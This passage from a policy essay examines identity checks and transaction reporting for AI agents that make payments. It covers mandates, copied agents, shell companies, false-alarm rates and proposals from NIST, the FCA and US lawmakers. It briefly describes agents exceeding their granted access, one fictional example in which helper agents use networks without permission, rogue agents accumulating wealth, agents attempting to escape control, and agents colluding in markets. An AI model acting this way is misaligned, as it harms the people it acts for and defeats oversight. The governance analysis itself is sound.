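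The roundtable's participants disagreed about how much new law agents require. Some called identity a red herring because similar situations already exist with other software. If a large shop provides an agent to help its customers, for example, the shop would be liable for the agent's mistakes. Others thought autonomy made a difference, and asked who should be responsible when an agent does something unexpected. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes a British official as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

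### What each step of a KYA check proves

Gordon reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, said in September 2026 that banks will need to know who an agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. Gong breaks this down into five checks: identity, capability, authority, provenance (how an action came about) and recourse (who can stop or remedy it). Suppose a card network applies these checks to the architect's agent.

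The network first gives the agent a lasting identifier and a secret cryptographic key. The agent signs each payment request with the key, and the network can check the signature without seeing the key. A valid signature proves that the sender had the key, but the sender could be a thief who copied it rather than the registered agent.

Many agents lack even this much identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by staff of the American standards agency, reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. Developers also give agents long-lasting access keys, which work for anyone who finds them and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Safer credentials expire quickly or work only if the sender proves it holds a separate key.

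A company can issue such credentials to its own agents, but a shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. Standards bodies such as FIDO, which develops alternatives to passwords, are looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user. NIST describes this work as in its early phases.

Next, the network links the identifier to a legal person. It could record the operator's company number, or link the agent to the architect's card, since the issuing bank has already checked the architect's identity. Either link proves that someone registered the agent under a verified name, but not that the named person still controls it. It may also fail to identify the principal, because a travel company could register one agent and use it for a million customers.

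Some registers do not verify the name, so an entry proves only that someone made it, as in a company register that nobody checks. ERC-8004, a design for public registers of agents on the Ethereum blockchain, lets developers list an agent's services and collect feedback about it. Gong cites two studies of these registers. One found that many entries were placeholders with no active agent behind them, and the other found that only a small subset included much evidence about the agent.

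The operator then declares the agent's capability, meaning the model and tools it uses, the tasks it performs and the results of any tests. The agent may behave differently on tasks the tests didn't cover. NIST warns that agents may use unexpected tools, or find forgotten credentials that give them more access than anyone intended. Gong also stresses that capability is different from permission. The architect's agent may be able to buy a $3,000 report, but the architect has allowed it to spend only $30.

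The mandate records that permission. The network can easily check fixed limits, such as a maximum price, a list of approved sellers or an expiry date. Much of the necessary technology already exists. For example, OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one service act for a user on another without the user's password, and newer extensions can describe each permission in more detail.

A valid mandate proves that someone with the architect's credentials approved those limits, but the architect may not have understood them. Participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable worried that consumers would find mandates confusing. They also expected consumers to give agents more open-ended instructions in conversation, which would make it less clear what the consumers had agreed to. Even a simple limit can cause problems, since a fixed maximum of £200 will block a £202 purchase that the shopper might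 gladly have made.

After registration, the network has to keep monitoring the agent. Gong suggests letting an agent make small payments to approved suppliers automatically, but having a person review any payment that goes to a new supplier or is for an unusual amount. A severe anomaly should suspend the agent's authority. To reconstruct a payment, an investigator would need the original instruction, the model version, the data the agent used and the receipt. There is no common standard yet for keeping these records together.

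The operator usually holds most of this evidence, so a dishonest operator could alter it. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent.

Finally, someone must be able to revoke the agent's authority. If the card network cancels the agent's token, the agent can no longer use the card, but it may still have stablecoins in a wallet the network does not control. Cancelling the token also does not recover money already spent.

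### Copied, altered and abandoned agents

Suppose the operator runs a thousand copies of the architect's agent, each with a monthly limit of $500. If each copy counts only its own spending, together they could spend $500,000 in a month. If they all use the same key, a seller cannot tell them apart, and cancelling the key to stop one faulty copy would stop them all.

Separate keys would solve the second problem, but the bank would then have to add up the spending of all the copies to enforce a single $500 limit. It can do this only if it can trace every key to the same principal. A tax office similarly uses a tax number to add up one person's accounts at several banks. Someone might also register a thousand agents under different names and have them recommend one another. Gong lists fake feedback and easily created identities among the main risks for systems that rate agents by reputation.

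An agent can also change while its identifier, owner and mandate stay the same. Model makers update their models on their own schedule, so an agent may start to behave differently even though its operator has changed nothing. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes an experiment with credit applications in which a model update moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not have reproduced the original refusal. An update could similarly lead a purchasing agent to choose a different seller.

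Recording the model's version helps, but Han argues that it does not preserve everything else that shaped the decision, such as how the agent's components work together. Han therefore proposes that firms renew an agent's authorisation whenever its model, its structure or the evidence they keep about it changes materially.

It may be hard to decide which changes are material. If a model maker released an update every month and every update counted as material, an operator with 10,000 agents would need 120,000 renewals a year. A card network could instead test each new model once and apply the result to every agent that uses it, but it would miss problems that arise only with certain tools.

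Agents can also hire other agents. The architect's agent might pay another agent $5 to search a specialist database. If the second agent only sells that service, it is an ordinary supplier, and the architect's mandate needs to cover only the $5 payment. If the architect's agent also passes on its authority to buy the report, the second agent should be able to spend no more than the remaining $25, and its credentials should be traceable to the architect.

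NIST mentions work on standards for passing permissions along such a chain and narrowing them at each step. Each agent may have a different operator, perhaps in a different country. One operator's poor records could make it impossible to trace a payment back to the architect.

If a shell company runs an agent, every step of the KYA check may succeed without identifying a human being. The company has a real registration number, the agent's key is valid, and a director has signed the mandate. As the shell-company experiment showed, customers can often get such a company without proving who they are. If the agent pays from the company's bank account, the bank should at least have asked who owns the company. A network that relied on the registration number alone would have less information than the bank.

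An agent may also keep running after its owner dies or the company operating it closes. A bank can freeze an account once it learns of the death or closure, and a card eventually expires. But an agent with a self-hosted wallet could keep paying for its own computing until its money ran out, or indefinitely if it earned enough.

To guard against abandoned agents, a mandate could expire unless the owner confirms it, perhaps every 90 days. A recent confirmation would show that someone was still in charge, as long as the operator could not automate it. Gong also argues that firms should plan how to shut agents down as well as how to approve them. But neither measure would stop an abandoned agent from buying from sellers who do not check mandates.

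### What firms and regulators have built

Ant International, Mastercard and Visa already have their own systems for agent payments. The shared framework they began work on in September 2026 is meant to let networks recognise agents more easily without each repeating the same checks. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), the companies' own press release, describes three parts:

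- **Traceability:** each agent has a link to a validated operator, cardholder, or business or other organisation.
- **Certification:** each agent must meet shared requirements for security and behaviour.
- **Monitoring:** the networks keep checking the agent's identity and transactions after they approve it.

Each network would still make its own decisions about agents. The traceability rule also leaves a gap, because linking an agent only to its operator may not identify the principal.

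In Singapore, the companies will work through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform that the country's central bank convenes. They will build on a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* attributes to the central bank. The press release gives no date for a finished standard.

The November pilots tested easier cases. In one, which Daly describes, the payments company Billtrust used Visa's system to recognise an agent, and another company, BILL, then paid an invoice the buyer had approved. In the Kinexys pilot, one customer's agent dealt with one bank agent, and later phases will test one agent dealing with many.

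The companies in both pilots had agreed to work together, so neither pilot tested whether a seller could safely accept a stranger's agent. A payments executive told Daly that until KYA checks become part of ordinary payment and anti-fraud systems, agents will remain limited to payments that a human has approved in advance.

NIST has also started with the agents that organisations run themselves. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial project, although later work could cover agents that deal with the public. Banks and shops will meet many external agents, and these are the agents they can control least.

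The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 2026 conference session. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments. The centre is still inviting feedback, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the American government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI). It plans to demonstrate how existing standards could identify agents and control what they may do, and then to publish a practical guide.

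Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has been asking financial firms to prepare for customers' agents as well as their own. *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, has an annex on the infrastructure agents would need. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the review recommended that the FCA develop a trusted framework for agents in finance. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCA said it planned such a framework, covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

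The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out the regulator's expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu, firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept an agent's payments at all. A regulated firm remains responsible for complying with the rules even if another company supplied its AI. A company cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider.

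A few days later, the regulator gave examples of good and poor practice and stressed that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The FCA also plans working sessions on agents with firms and policymakers, so its approach may still change.

American lawmakers raised similar questions at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September. They pressed the stablecoin issuer Circle on what identity controls are necessary when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Circle's Heath Tarbert told them that agents need programmable payment systems that work around the clock. Circle has a commercial interest in that argument because it would benefit if agents paid with its stablecoin.

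Card networks and merchants may decide, before lawmakers do, which agents can make payments. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that some payment schemes are open only to registered agents. Participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable expected merchants to choose which agents they would accept. An operator that wanted access to customers' cards would have a strong reason to register, much as foreign banks complied with FATCA to keep their American income. But the participants also warned that choosing between agents would give merchants considerable market power, and that large technology companies would want people to use the companies' own agents.

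### Whether an identity check can reveal intention

An agent can pass a KYA check and still make a payment its principal never wanted. For example, a registered agent with a valid key could have bought the architect the useless report on soundproofing. A fraudster can also pass the check by registering an agent under a real name and signing a valid mandate.

Supporters of mandates reply that a signed mandate is evidence of what the principal wanted, and Mastercard calls its system Verifiable Intent. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review describes a need for "goal data", which records what the agent is trying to achieve, for whom and why. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry coalitions asked NIST for records that clearly separate what a human intended from what an agent did. If the architect had asked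 for a report on heat insulation, such a record would show that the agent got it wrong. But if the architect wrote only "insulation materials", the record could not show which kind the architect meant.

A bank or operator could instead ask the principal to approve each payment. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending a person repeated login requests until one is accepted. Some model makers are working on ways for a person to approve an agent's plan in advance, so that the agent does not have to ask at every step. This should work well for predictable tasks, but less well if the agent finds an option that the plan did not cover.

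KYC does not reveal intention either. A bank that checks a café owner's passport does not learn whether the owner will deposit the proceeds of crime, but investigators will know whom to question if the deposits look suspicious. KYA could help in the same way with agents. After the mistaken purchase, the architect and the seller would know which operator to contact, but they would still have to settle who should bear the $20 loss.

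## What reports on agents' transactions could achieve

Regular reports on what agents spend could help a supervisor find agents that exceed their principals' limits, pass on the proceeds of fraud or keep paying after their owners have died. The reports would work best for cards and bank accounts, where a regulated firm has already identified the customer. They would miss any harm that involves no payment, such as the attack on Hugging Face. If misuse is rare, even an accurate test would raise more than a hundred false alarms for every real case, unless it used better identity data or covered fewer agents.

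### The conditions behind account reporting

Six conditions explain much of what account reporting achieved with people and companies, and it usually failed where one of them was missing.

| Condition | In account reporting | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| Few, regulated intermediaries | Supervised banks held many of the accounts | Met for cards and bank accounts, but not for self-hosted wallets |
| A reporter independent of the customer | Most banks gained little from hiding one customer's income | Met for banks, doubtful for operators |
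| A stable identifier | Tax numbers, where banks had them | Weak for agents, stronger for principals |
| A declaration to compare with | The tax return | Possible if the principal signs a mandate |
| A penalty | Fines, and FATCA's 30% deduction | Possible, but untested |
| Wide membership | More than 100 jurisdictions | Not yet |

Operators could report on the wallets that no bank sees, but almost anyone can run an agent, and most operators have no financial supervisor. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with companies that run agents or models as a service, because those companies can already see the inputs and outputs. They acknowledge that people can avoid these companies by downloading a model and running it themselves, but suggest that firms renting out computing power might still notice a very large deployment.

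Operators are also not independent enough. The principal either pays the operator or is the operator, so an operator's report would have the same weakness as one from the dentist's Cyprus company. A card issuer has much less to gain from hiding an agent's overspending than an operator does.

Identifiers are a harder problem. Agents can copy themselves, split into different versions or merge, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want an identity system that works for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as for one that lasts 20 years. A separate report on the 20-millisecond agent would be useless. A bank could instead file all its reports under the principal's number and list the agents beneath it. Chan and colleagues mention a precedent. The CFTC, which regulates American derivatives markets, collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add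 up what they hold with different brokers.

One penalty could be exclusion from trade. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that governments register agents and require anyone who does business with an agent to check its registration. Revoking the registration would work as an "off-switch", because nobody could legally trade with the agent. FATCA put similar pressure on foreign banks. Banks may also need a financial reason to look for misuse. British payment firms must reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, and Pinsent Masons expects the rules will probably have to cover agents that fraudsters manipulate. A bank that bore those losses would want to catch payments outside the agent's mandate, even if no supervisor required it to.

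Wide membership would take years. The travel rule for crypto firms dates from 2019, and the FATF found in 2026 that 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed laws to implement it, up from 73% a year earlier. It also found that organised criminals were exploiting gaps in how countries apply the rules. The G20 gave automatic exchange its political backing, but it may not back reporting on agents' transactions. In September 2026, American officials urged G20 members to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

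### A sketch of a reporting duty

The following duty is only a sketch, meant to make the comparison with account reporting concrete. The firm that holds the principal's money would file the report, whether it is a bank, a card issuer or a company that keeps stablecoins for customers. Suppose a furniture maker uses a purchasing agent that pays from its bank account. Each quarter, the bank would report these fields:

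| Field | Example | Where the bank gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The furniture maker's company number | Its KYC file |
| Agent, operator and model | The agent's registered identifier, the software company that runs it and the model it uses | The agent's registration |
| Contact | The person who can suspend the agent | The agent's registration |
| Mandate limits | Up to $50,000 a quarter, to timber and hardware suppliers only | The signed mandate |
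| Totals by type of counterparty | $31,000 to timber and hardware suppliers, $9,000 to a crypto exchange, $6,000 to a cloud-computing firm | Its payment records |
| Refused payments | 14 payments worth $3,800 | Its payment records |

The agent spent $46,000, which is within its limit, so a report with only the total would look normal. The breakdown shows that $15,000 went to sellers in categories its mandate does not cover. Card networks already assign category codes to sellers, so a bank could produce this breakdown for card payments without knowing what the agent bought.

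The duty would apply when a principal's agents at one firm together spent more than $10,000 in a quarter. Because the threshold applies to the principal, the furniture maker could not avoid the duty by dividing its purchases among a hundred copies of the agent, though it could still do so by dividing them among several banks. The architect, whose agent may spend at most $500 a month, would never appear in a report.

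The bank would send the report to its own country's financial supervisor, which would forward it if the principal lived abroad. The bank would also send the principal a copy. The furniture maker may be able to explain the $15,000 at once, perhaps because a manager approved the cloud services separately, and this would save the supervisor an inquiry.

### Yearly summaries, transaction feeds and alerts

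A yearly summary would cost the least, but it would arrive late. The CRS's long delays are acceptable for tax because the taxpayer will usually still be there. A fraudster, however, could start an agent, collect money and shut it down within a week. Yearly totals would be more useful for measuring how much agents spend, which is largely unknown.

A transaction feed would show the supervisor every payment as it happened. If 10 million agents each made 20 payments a day, the feed would contain 73 billion records a year, compared with the 171 million accounts that tax authorities exchanged data on in 2024. Only a feed would let the supervisor see within hours that agents at many banks were doing the same thing. It would also give the government a detailed record of what everyone with a shopping agent buys.

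Under an alert-only duty, firms would watch the payments themselves and notify the supervisor only when something looked wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that this monitoring does not require anyone to store the data, just as a messaging app can delete a harmful message without keeping a log of the conversation. They think such monitoring suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, because the system has to decide immediately. When an agent attempts an unusually large transaction, for example, the company running the agent could pause the transaction until the user confirms it.

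Alerts have the weaknesses of suspicious-transaction reports. A firm that fears a fine will send too many, and a supervisor cannot tell whether a firm that sends none has well-behaved customers or is not checking. A quarterly summary would help with the second problem by showing how much agent spending each firm handled. The most practical design may therefore combine quarterly summaries with immediate alerts for a few clear breaches. Each firm would keep the individual payment records and hand them over if an investigator gave a good reason.

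### What could replace the tax return

A tax office compares a bank's report with the tax return, and an agent's payments need a similar benchmark.

The signed mandate is the most natural record to check these reports against. A principal signs it before the agent spends anything and usually wants to know if the agent disobeys, whereas a taxpayer fills in a return after earning the income and may gain by leaving some of it out. Pinsent Masons describes one possible form of mandate, in which the user links an agent to an account and the agent then presents a token limited in time and scope. The bank could read the limits from the token.

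If a bank can read the limits, it can refuse any payment that breaks them, which leaves little to report. Reports add most when no single firm can enforce the limit. Suppose the furniture maker's agent is allowed to spend $50,000 in total but can use a card, a bank account and a stablecoin wallet at three different firms. It could spend $30,000 through each, and only someone who received all three firms' reports would see that it had spent $90,000.

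*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, proposes putting the limits on an agent's authority in a public register. The register might show that an agent can commit its owner to at most $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A seller could check this almost instantly, and a payment outside the limits would fail. This would prevent many breaches, but a seller checking a $9,000 order could not tell whether the agent had already spent $9,000 elsewhere unless the register also kept running totals.

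A mandate is useless as a benchmark if it allows everything or if a fraudster signed it.

The principal's own records can show whether an authorised purchase was sensible. The Mills Review calls for "outcome data", which Addleshaw Goddard describes as a record of what an agent's actions led to and whether it met its objective. If the furniture maker paid for 400 oak boards and its warehouse received 40, the shortfall would appear in the warehouse records but not in the bank's report or the mandate.

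These records may not explain the agent's choice. Han distinguishes between explaining a decision and reproducing it, and argues that a firm may be able to do one without the other. A bank might rerun its agents' review of a suspicious payment and get the same answer without learning why the agents escalated the case. Dishonest principals could also invent records. The FCA warns in a horizon scan, summarised on the legal website Mondaq, that AI could fabricate audit trails, negotiation emails and shipping documents to hide a financial crime.

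Sellers could provide a more independent check by reporting what they received from each agent, which a supervisor could compare with the bank's figures. An honest timber supplier has no reason to help the furniture maker's agent hide an order. But adding sellers' reports would double the number of reports, and the check would fail if the two sides were working together, as linked wallets often seemed to be on x402. Seller reporting would make most sense for large payments between businesses, where the seller already keeps an invoice.

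### Harms that would show in the data

Spending beyond the mandate would be the easiest harm to find, because the supervisor or the principal could compare the totals with the limits. Fraud would be harder to identify. An agent that collects small sums from hundreds of strangers and quickly sends the money abroad may be working for a fraudster, but an honest ticket seller's agent might report the same totals. The report would be more useful alongside victims' complaints. If 20 people complained about payments to the same account, the supervisor could use the report to see which agent used the account and on whose behalf.

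Banks already check payments against sanctions lists, so a report would add little when an agent pays a sanctioned company directly. Reports could help when the agent pays through other agents. If every payment in the chain went through a firm that reports, the supervisor could follow the money to the final recipient.

An agent might also accumulate money with no living principal. Its balance would grow, but nobody would withdraw the profits or renew its mandate. A supervisor could find such agents by comparing the principals named in the reports with registers of deaths and dissolved companies. Hadfield and colleagues worry about rogue agents that accumulate wealth on their own, and observe that the new payment protocols mostly standardise transactions and do not address accumulation. They also expect an agent that banks turn away to move to cryptocurrencies, where no bank would report its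 balance.

Reports from many firms could reveal that agents are acting alike, a pattern no single bank can see. Chan and colleagues note that one agent moving investments quickly may be harmless, but a vast number doing so could crash a stock market. Agents built on the same model may also share its faults. If the furniture maker's agent began to overpay for timber after a model update, agents at hundreds of other companies might do the same, and the model field in the reports would help connect the cases. The FCA's scan warns that groups of agents could collude or manipulate markets without any human intending it, and that current monitoring may not recognise the pattern. Quarterly totals would come far too late to stop a crash, so this harm calls for alerts or a limited transaction feed.

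### Harms that would not show

Some harmful purchases look the same as harmless ones in a transaction report. An agent could rent computing power to attack a hospital's network, and the report would show the same cloud-computing total as one for a company hosting a website.

Other harms involve no payment. A record of every payment on the day of the Hugging Face attack might have contained nothing about it. *How to Count AIs* opens with a fictional example in which a family lets an AI assistant speed up its slow internet. The assistant's many helper agents use nearby networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. When the FBI arrives three months later, nobody can establish which agent made the decision. Financial records would not help, because using the networks cost nothing.

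The same article mentions a pedestrian struck by an AI-operated vehicle and the victim of a deepfake. Neither had any transaction with the agent that harmed them. An identifier on the agent might help such victims, but a report on its spending would not.

### How many alerts would be false

Suppose 10 million agents make payments and criminals misuse 1,000 of them. Suppose also that a monitoring system detects 90% of the misused agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

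True alerts: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

False alerts: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the alerts would be true. Honest agents outnumber misused ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a small error rate among honest agents would produce far more alerts than all the misused agents would. Catching every misused agent would add only another 100 true alerts.

If an analyst needed half an hour per alert, reviewing the alerts from a single round of checks would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 28 people. A supervisor could manage that once, but if the system tested every agent daily and made new mistakes each time, it would produce more than 36 million false alerts a year.

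Better identity data would remove some false alerts. Suppose 300 accounts order the same car part within a minute, which looks like coordinated fraud. If the identifiers show that the accounts belong to branches of one repair chain using its registered agent, the bank can ignore the pattern. The supervisor could also check fewer agents, for example the 200,000 that move the most money. The table assumes that better data cuts the false alert rate to 0.1% and that half of the misused agents are among the 200,000.

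| Agents checked | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Misused agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 100 |
| All 10 million | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% | 100 |
| The top 200,000 | 1% | 450 | 1,995 | 18% | 550 |
| The top 200,000 | 0.1% | 450 | 200 | 69% | 550 |

With both changes, most alerts would be worth investigating, but the supervisor would miss more than half of the misused agents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the smaller agents do.

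These rates are invented, and the results depend heavily on how common misuse is. If criminals misused 1 in 1,000 agents, about 8% of the alerts in the first row would be true, instead of 0.9%.

The Danish audits had better results than any in this table because they compared two figures for the same person, whereas a search for suspicious-looking patterns has no such comparison. This is a reason to base alerts on breaches of the mandate where possible. A payment above the mandate's limit is a breach by definition, so most false alarms would come from errors in the data or from changes to the mandate that the bank had not received.

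### Who has proposed registers and logs

Most existing proposals would register agents or require someone to keep records of what the agents do. None of the proposals described here would give a government regular totals of what agents spend.

US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that providers of consumer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. They would also have to keep real-time records of an agent's actions and show them to the user. An agent could not act against its user's instructions or reasonable interests, and a provider that broke the rules could lose its registration. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that providers could be fined for each affected user. According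 to a summary from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), agents would also have to make clear to websites that they had valid authorisation.

The draft is mainly meant to help small companies' agents compete on large platforms, so the records are for the user rather than a supervisor. It would also stop providers from sharing users' data unless the service reasonably required it. If Congress later wanted providers to report transactions, it would have to make an exception to that rule.

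Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026 in response to the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. According to Axios, the bill would have NIST write standards for tamper-proof logs and for a continuous inventory of each organisation's agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Few AI bills had made much progress in Congress that year.

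The European Union already has a register of high-risk AI systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that it records only that a system exists and who provides it. It does not track what the system does, and it probably leaves out most agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests linking every agent that makes a contract or a transaction to a person or organisation legally responsible for its actions.

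Researchers disagree about whether registration has to be compulsory. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives the agent an identifier, standard registration adds legal protections, and full registration requires a surety bond, which is money set aside to pay claims. Werbach expects the protections and a new insurance market to attract agents without a government mandate.

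Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think a voluntary register would leave out the agents that matter most. Customers can insist on dealing with a registered agent, but accident victims don't choose which agent harms them. Some agents will present false credentials, and some sellers prefer not to know who is paying them. The three would require agents to show credentials and businesses to check them, and would penalize either for failing to do so. Hadfield adds that a private register can govern only its own members. The history of offshore accounts supports them, since people with something to hide rarely reported themselves until someone else was about to report them. A voluntary register might still be enough for ordinary trade between honest companies.

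AI companies could supply incident data. Hadfield and colleagues propose that they publish quarterly "model deployment cards" with figures on misuse, incidents reported to the police and agents' attempts to escape control. The cards would include some harms that involve no payment, but the companies would be reporting on their own products.

### Objections on cost and privacy

Checks on customers are already expensive for banks, and a new kind of report would add to the cost. Supporters reply that agents can document themselves. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt observes that developers can design an agent to record its activities automatically, which is hard to do with a human employee. Hadfield and colleagues similarly say that AI companies already have most of the data for their deployment cards. But someone still has to check the records, and Kolt accepts that agents are too fast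 and too numerous for traditional monitoring. For banks, collecting and updating mandates would probably be the largest new cost. *How to Count AIs* suggests limiting the rules to high-risk fields such as finance and health care, and a high spending threshold would have a similar effect.

The privacy objection is stronger. Chan and colleagues warn that if people use agents for most of their daily business, information about the agents is also information about the people. It may even be easier to collect, because so much of it passes through a few companies, and governments could abuse it. They suggest giving each authority only the information it needs. A supervisor might receive only totals without names, and would have to show a compelling reason before seeing an individual's records.

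Another way to protect privacy is to hide the principal's name from the seller. In the plan Hadfield and colleagues describe, the agent would show an identifier that, like a car's number plate, means nothing to a passer-by but can be linked to a person through a register. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through a legal process if the agent caused harm. *How to Count AIs* compares its own version to a card payment, where the shop knows that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is.

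Registration could also affect people who don't use agents, because they may have to prove to websites that they are human. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that human buyers would face only the checks they face today, but that would be true only if sellers can already tell humans from agents.

Releasing names only after harm protects privacy well, but it brings back the main weakness of exchange on request, which is that an authority must already know whom to ask about. This matters less when someone has lost money, because the victim knows that something happened and can ask the register for a name. But nobody would ask about an agent that was quietly building up a fortune for a dead owner, or about one that overspent across three banks without its principal noticing. Finding those agents requires reports that arrive without a request, so the many principals whose agents have done nothing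 wrong would lose some privacy too.

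## Where reporting duties for agents would fail

Most of the weaknesses that let money escape account reporting would reappear if governments made firms report on agents. Agents could split their spending, use unregulated wallets and pass as ordinary customers more easily than people can. Hiding behind a shell company would be about as easy as it is now. Two other problems would be largely new. Payments can settle before anyone reads a report, and an agent may misstate who it is without its principal knowing. Spending limits and liability on the principal would cover some of these gaps, but liability works only if the victim can find the principal.

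### Payments that no reporting firm handles

When automatic exchange began, some people moved their deposits to countries that had not joined. Agents could also do business from such countries. A speaker at Clifford Chance's roundtable called agent payments "jurisdiction-blind", but all the rules under discussion were national. Several participants doubted that governments would agree on cross-border rules and expected separate national systems instead.

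An agent that used a bank in a non-participating country would still need someone to open an account there, so this gap would be about as large as the one in the CRS. Self-hosted wallets create a larger gap because they require no account anywhere. Gong expects experiments with agents to happen first in decentralised finance, where software can already trade through such wallets. If so, agents' spending may grow fastest where no firm has a duty to report it.

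FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) calls transfers between self-hosted wallets a key vulnerability because they involve no firm with anti-money-laundering duties. By mid-2025, more than 250 stablecoins were in circulation, worth more than $300 billion in total.

Governments can still require checks where tokens are exchanged for bank money. A timber supplier that accepts stablecoins needs bank money for wages and taxes, so it will probably sell the tokens through an exchange that must identify it. But this check doesn't identify the principal whose agent bought the timber. The exchange would have to trace the tokens back to find the principal, and the trail may end at a wallet with no known owner.

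The check also misses tokens that nobody converts into bank money. The FATF has seen criminals buy prohibited goods with stablecoins without cashing out through an intermediary, although it has little data on how common this is. Agents may need bank money less than people do, because they can spend stablecoins on the data and computing power they use.

Regulators can also act through stablecoin issuers. The FATF reports that several jurisdictions have adopted new approaches, such as requiring issuers to be able to freeze tokens or block particular addresses. But someone must first identify the suspicious address, and some stablecoins run on automated contracts with no central company to carry out a freeze or block.

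### Agents that look human

The CRS relies on customers to declare where they live, and a false declaration can send a report to the wrong country. Reporting on agents would similarly rely on someone declaring that software is making the payments. If an agent uses its principal's card number or banking password, the payment looks to the bank like one the principal made.

This gap would probably be wider than the one for tax residence, because it does not require customers to be dishonest. People who share their passwords with agents for convenience would also be missing from the reports.

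Banks could look for signs of automation instead, but their fraud systems tend to treat any automated payment as suspicious. Participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable knew of no satisfactory solution. If banks blocked many of these payments, even honest operators would have a reason to make their agents look human.

A better remedy is to give principals a reason to register their agents. The participants expected merchants to ask for a certificate, much as card companies require them to meet a security standard, and thought that uncertified agents would find few places to trade. Banks could also offer registered agents faster approval or clearer rights to a refund. These benefits would attract honest principals, but a merchant can turn away an uncertified agent only if it notices that the buyer is an agent.

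### Copies that stay below a threshold

People have long divided money to stay below reporting thresholds, and agents would make this much easier. Someone who divides a balance among ten companies has to form all ten, but an operator can copy an agent almost for free. *How to Count AIs* describes starting a new copy of a model as "millions of times easier" than stealing an identity or creating a company. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable noted that software can also create millions of wallets in seconds.

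Mao and colleagues list 12 ways a weakness in one part of an agent system can cause harm in another, including splitting payments. American rules, for example, require reports on suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. Each payment below such a threshold may look harmless even if the total does not. Mao and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring cumulative exposure, the total across many payments. The reporting duty sketched earlier does this within each firm, because its threshold applies to the principal rather than to each agent.

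But a bank can add up only the payments it sees. If the furniture maker happened to divide its $46,000 of quarterly spending equally among five firms, each would see $9,200, below the $10,000 threshold, and none would file a report. To find the total, the supervisor would need reports on smaller amounts too, which would bring in many more small customers, raise banks' costs and reduce privacy. With a shared register, the supervisor could apply the lower threshold only to principals that use agents at several firms, but unregistered agents would still escape it.

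### Shell companies as principals

A limit per principal also assumes that each principal has only one identifying number, but someone who owns twenty shell companies has twenty. At first this problem would be about as serious for agents as for bank accounts, since forming a company still takes a filing and usually a fee.

The Common Reporting Standard treats a company with mainly trading income as active, so its bank does not have to name the owners. This gap could become more serious as AI agents take over more of a company's work. Most trading businesses have needed staff, stock or premises, but a company whose agents buy and resell data could earn real trading income without any of them. Trading income would then be weaker evidence that a company is more than a front for its owner.

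A reporting duty for agents should therefore require the bank to name a human owner for every company, active or not. This would close the exemption, but the bank would still depend largely on what the company tells it.

### Small operators and openly available models

Small operators would report on themselves, much like the dentist's Cyprus company. There could be far more of these operators than there are companies like that, because running an agent is much easier than running an investment company.

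Mao and colleagues propose that whoever deploys an agent should prove their identity at the start, and that the company running the platform should monitor payments for money laundering. The agent would have no regulatory status. This arrangement suits a company with thousands of customers on its platform, because it has little reason to protect any one of them. It fails if the owner of the furniture maker runs the agent on an office computer, because the same person would then deploy the agent, run the platform and file the reports.

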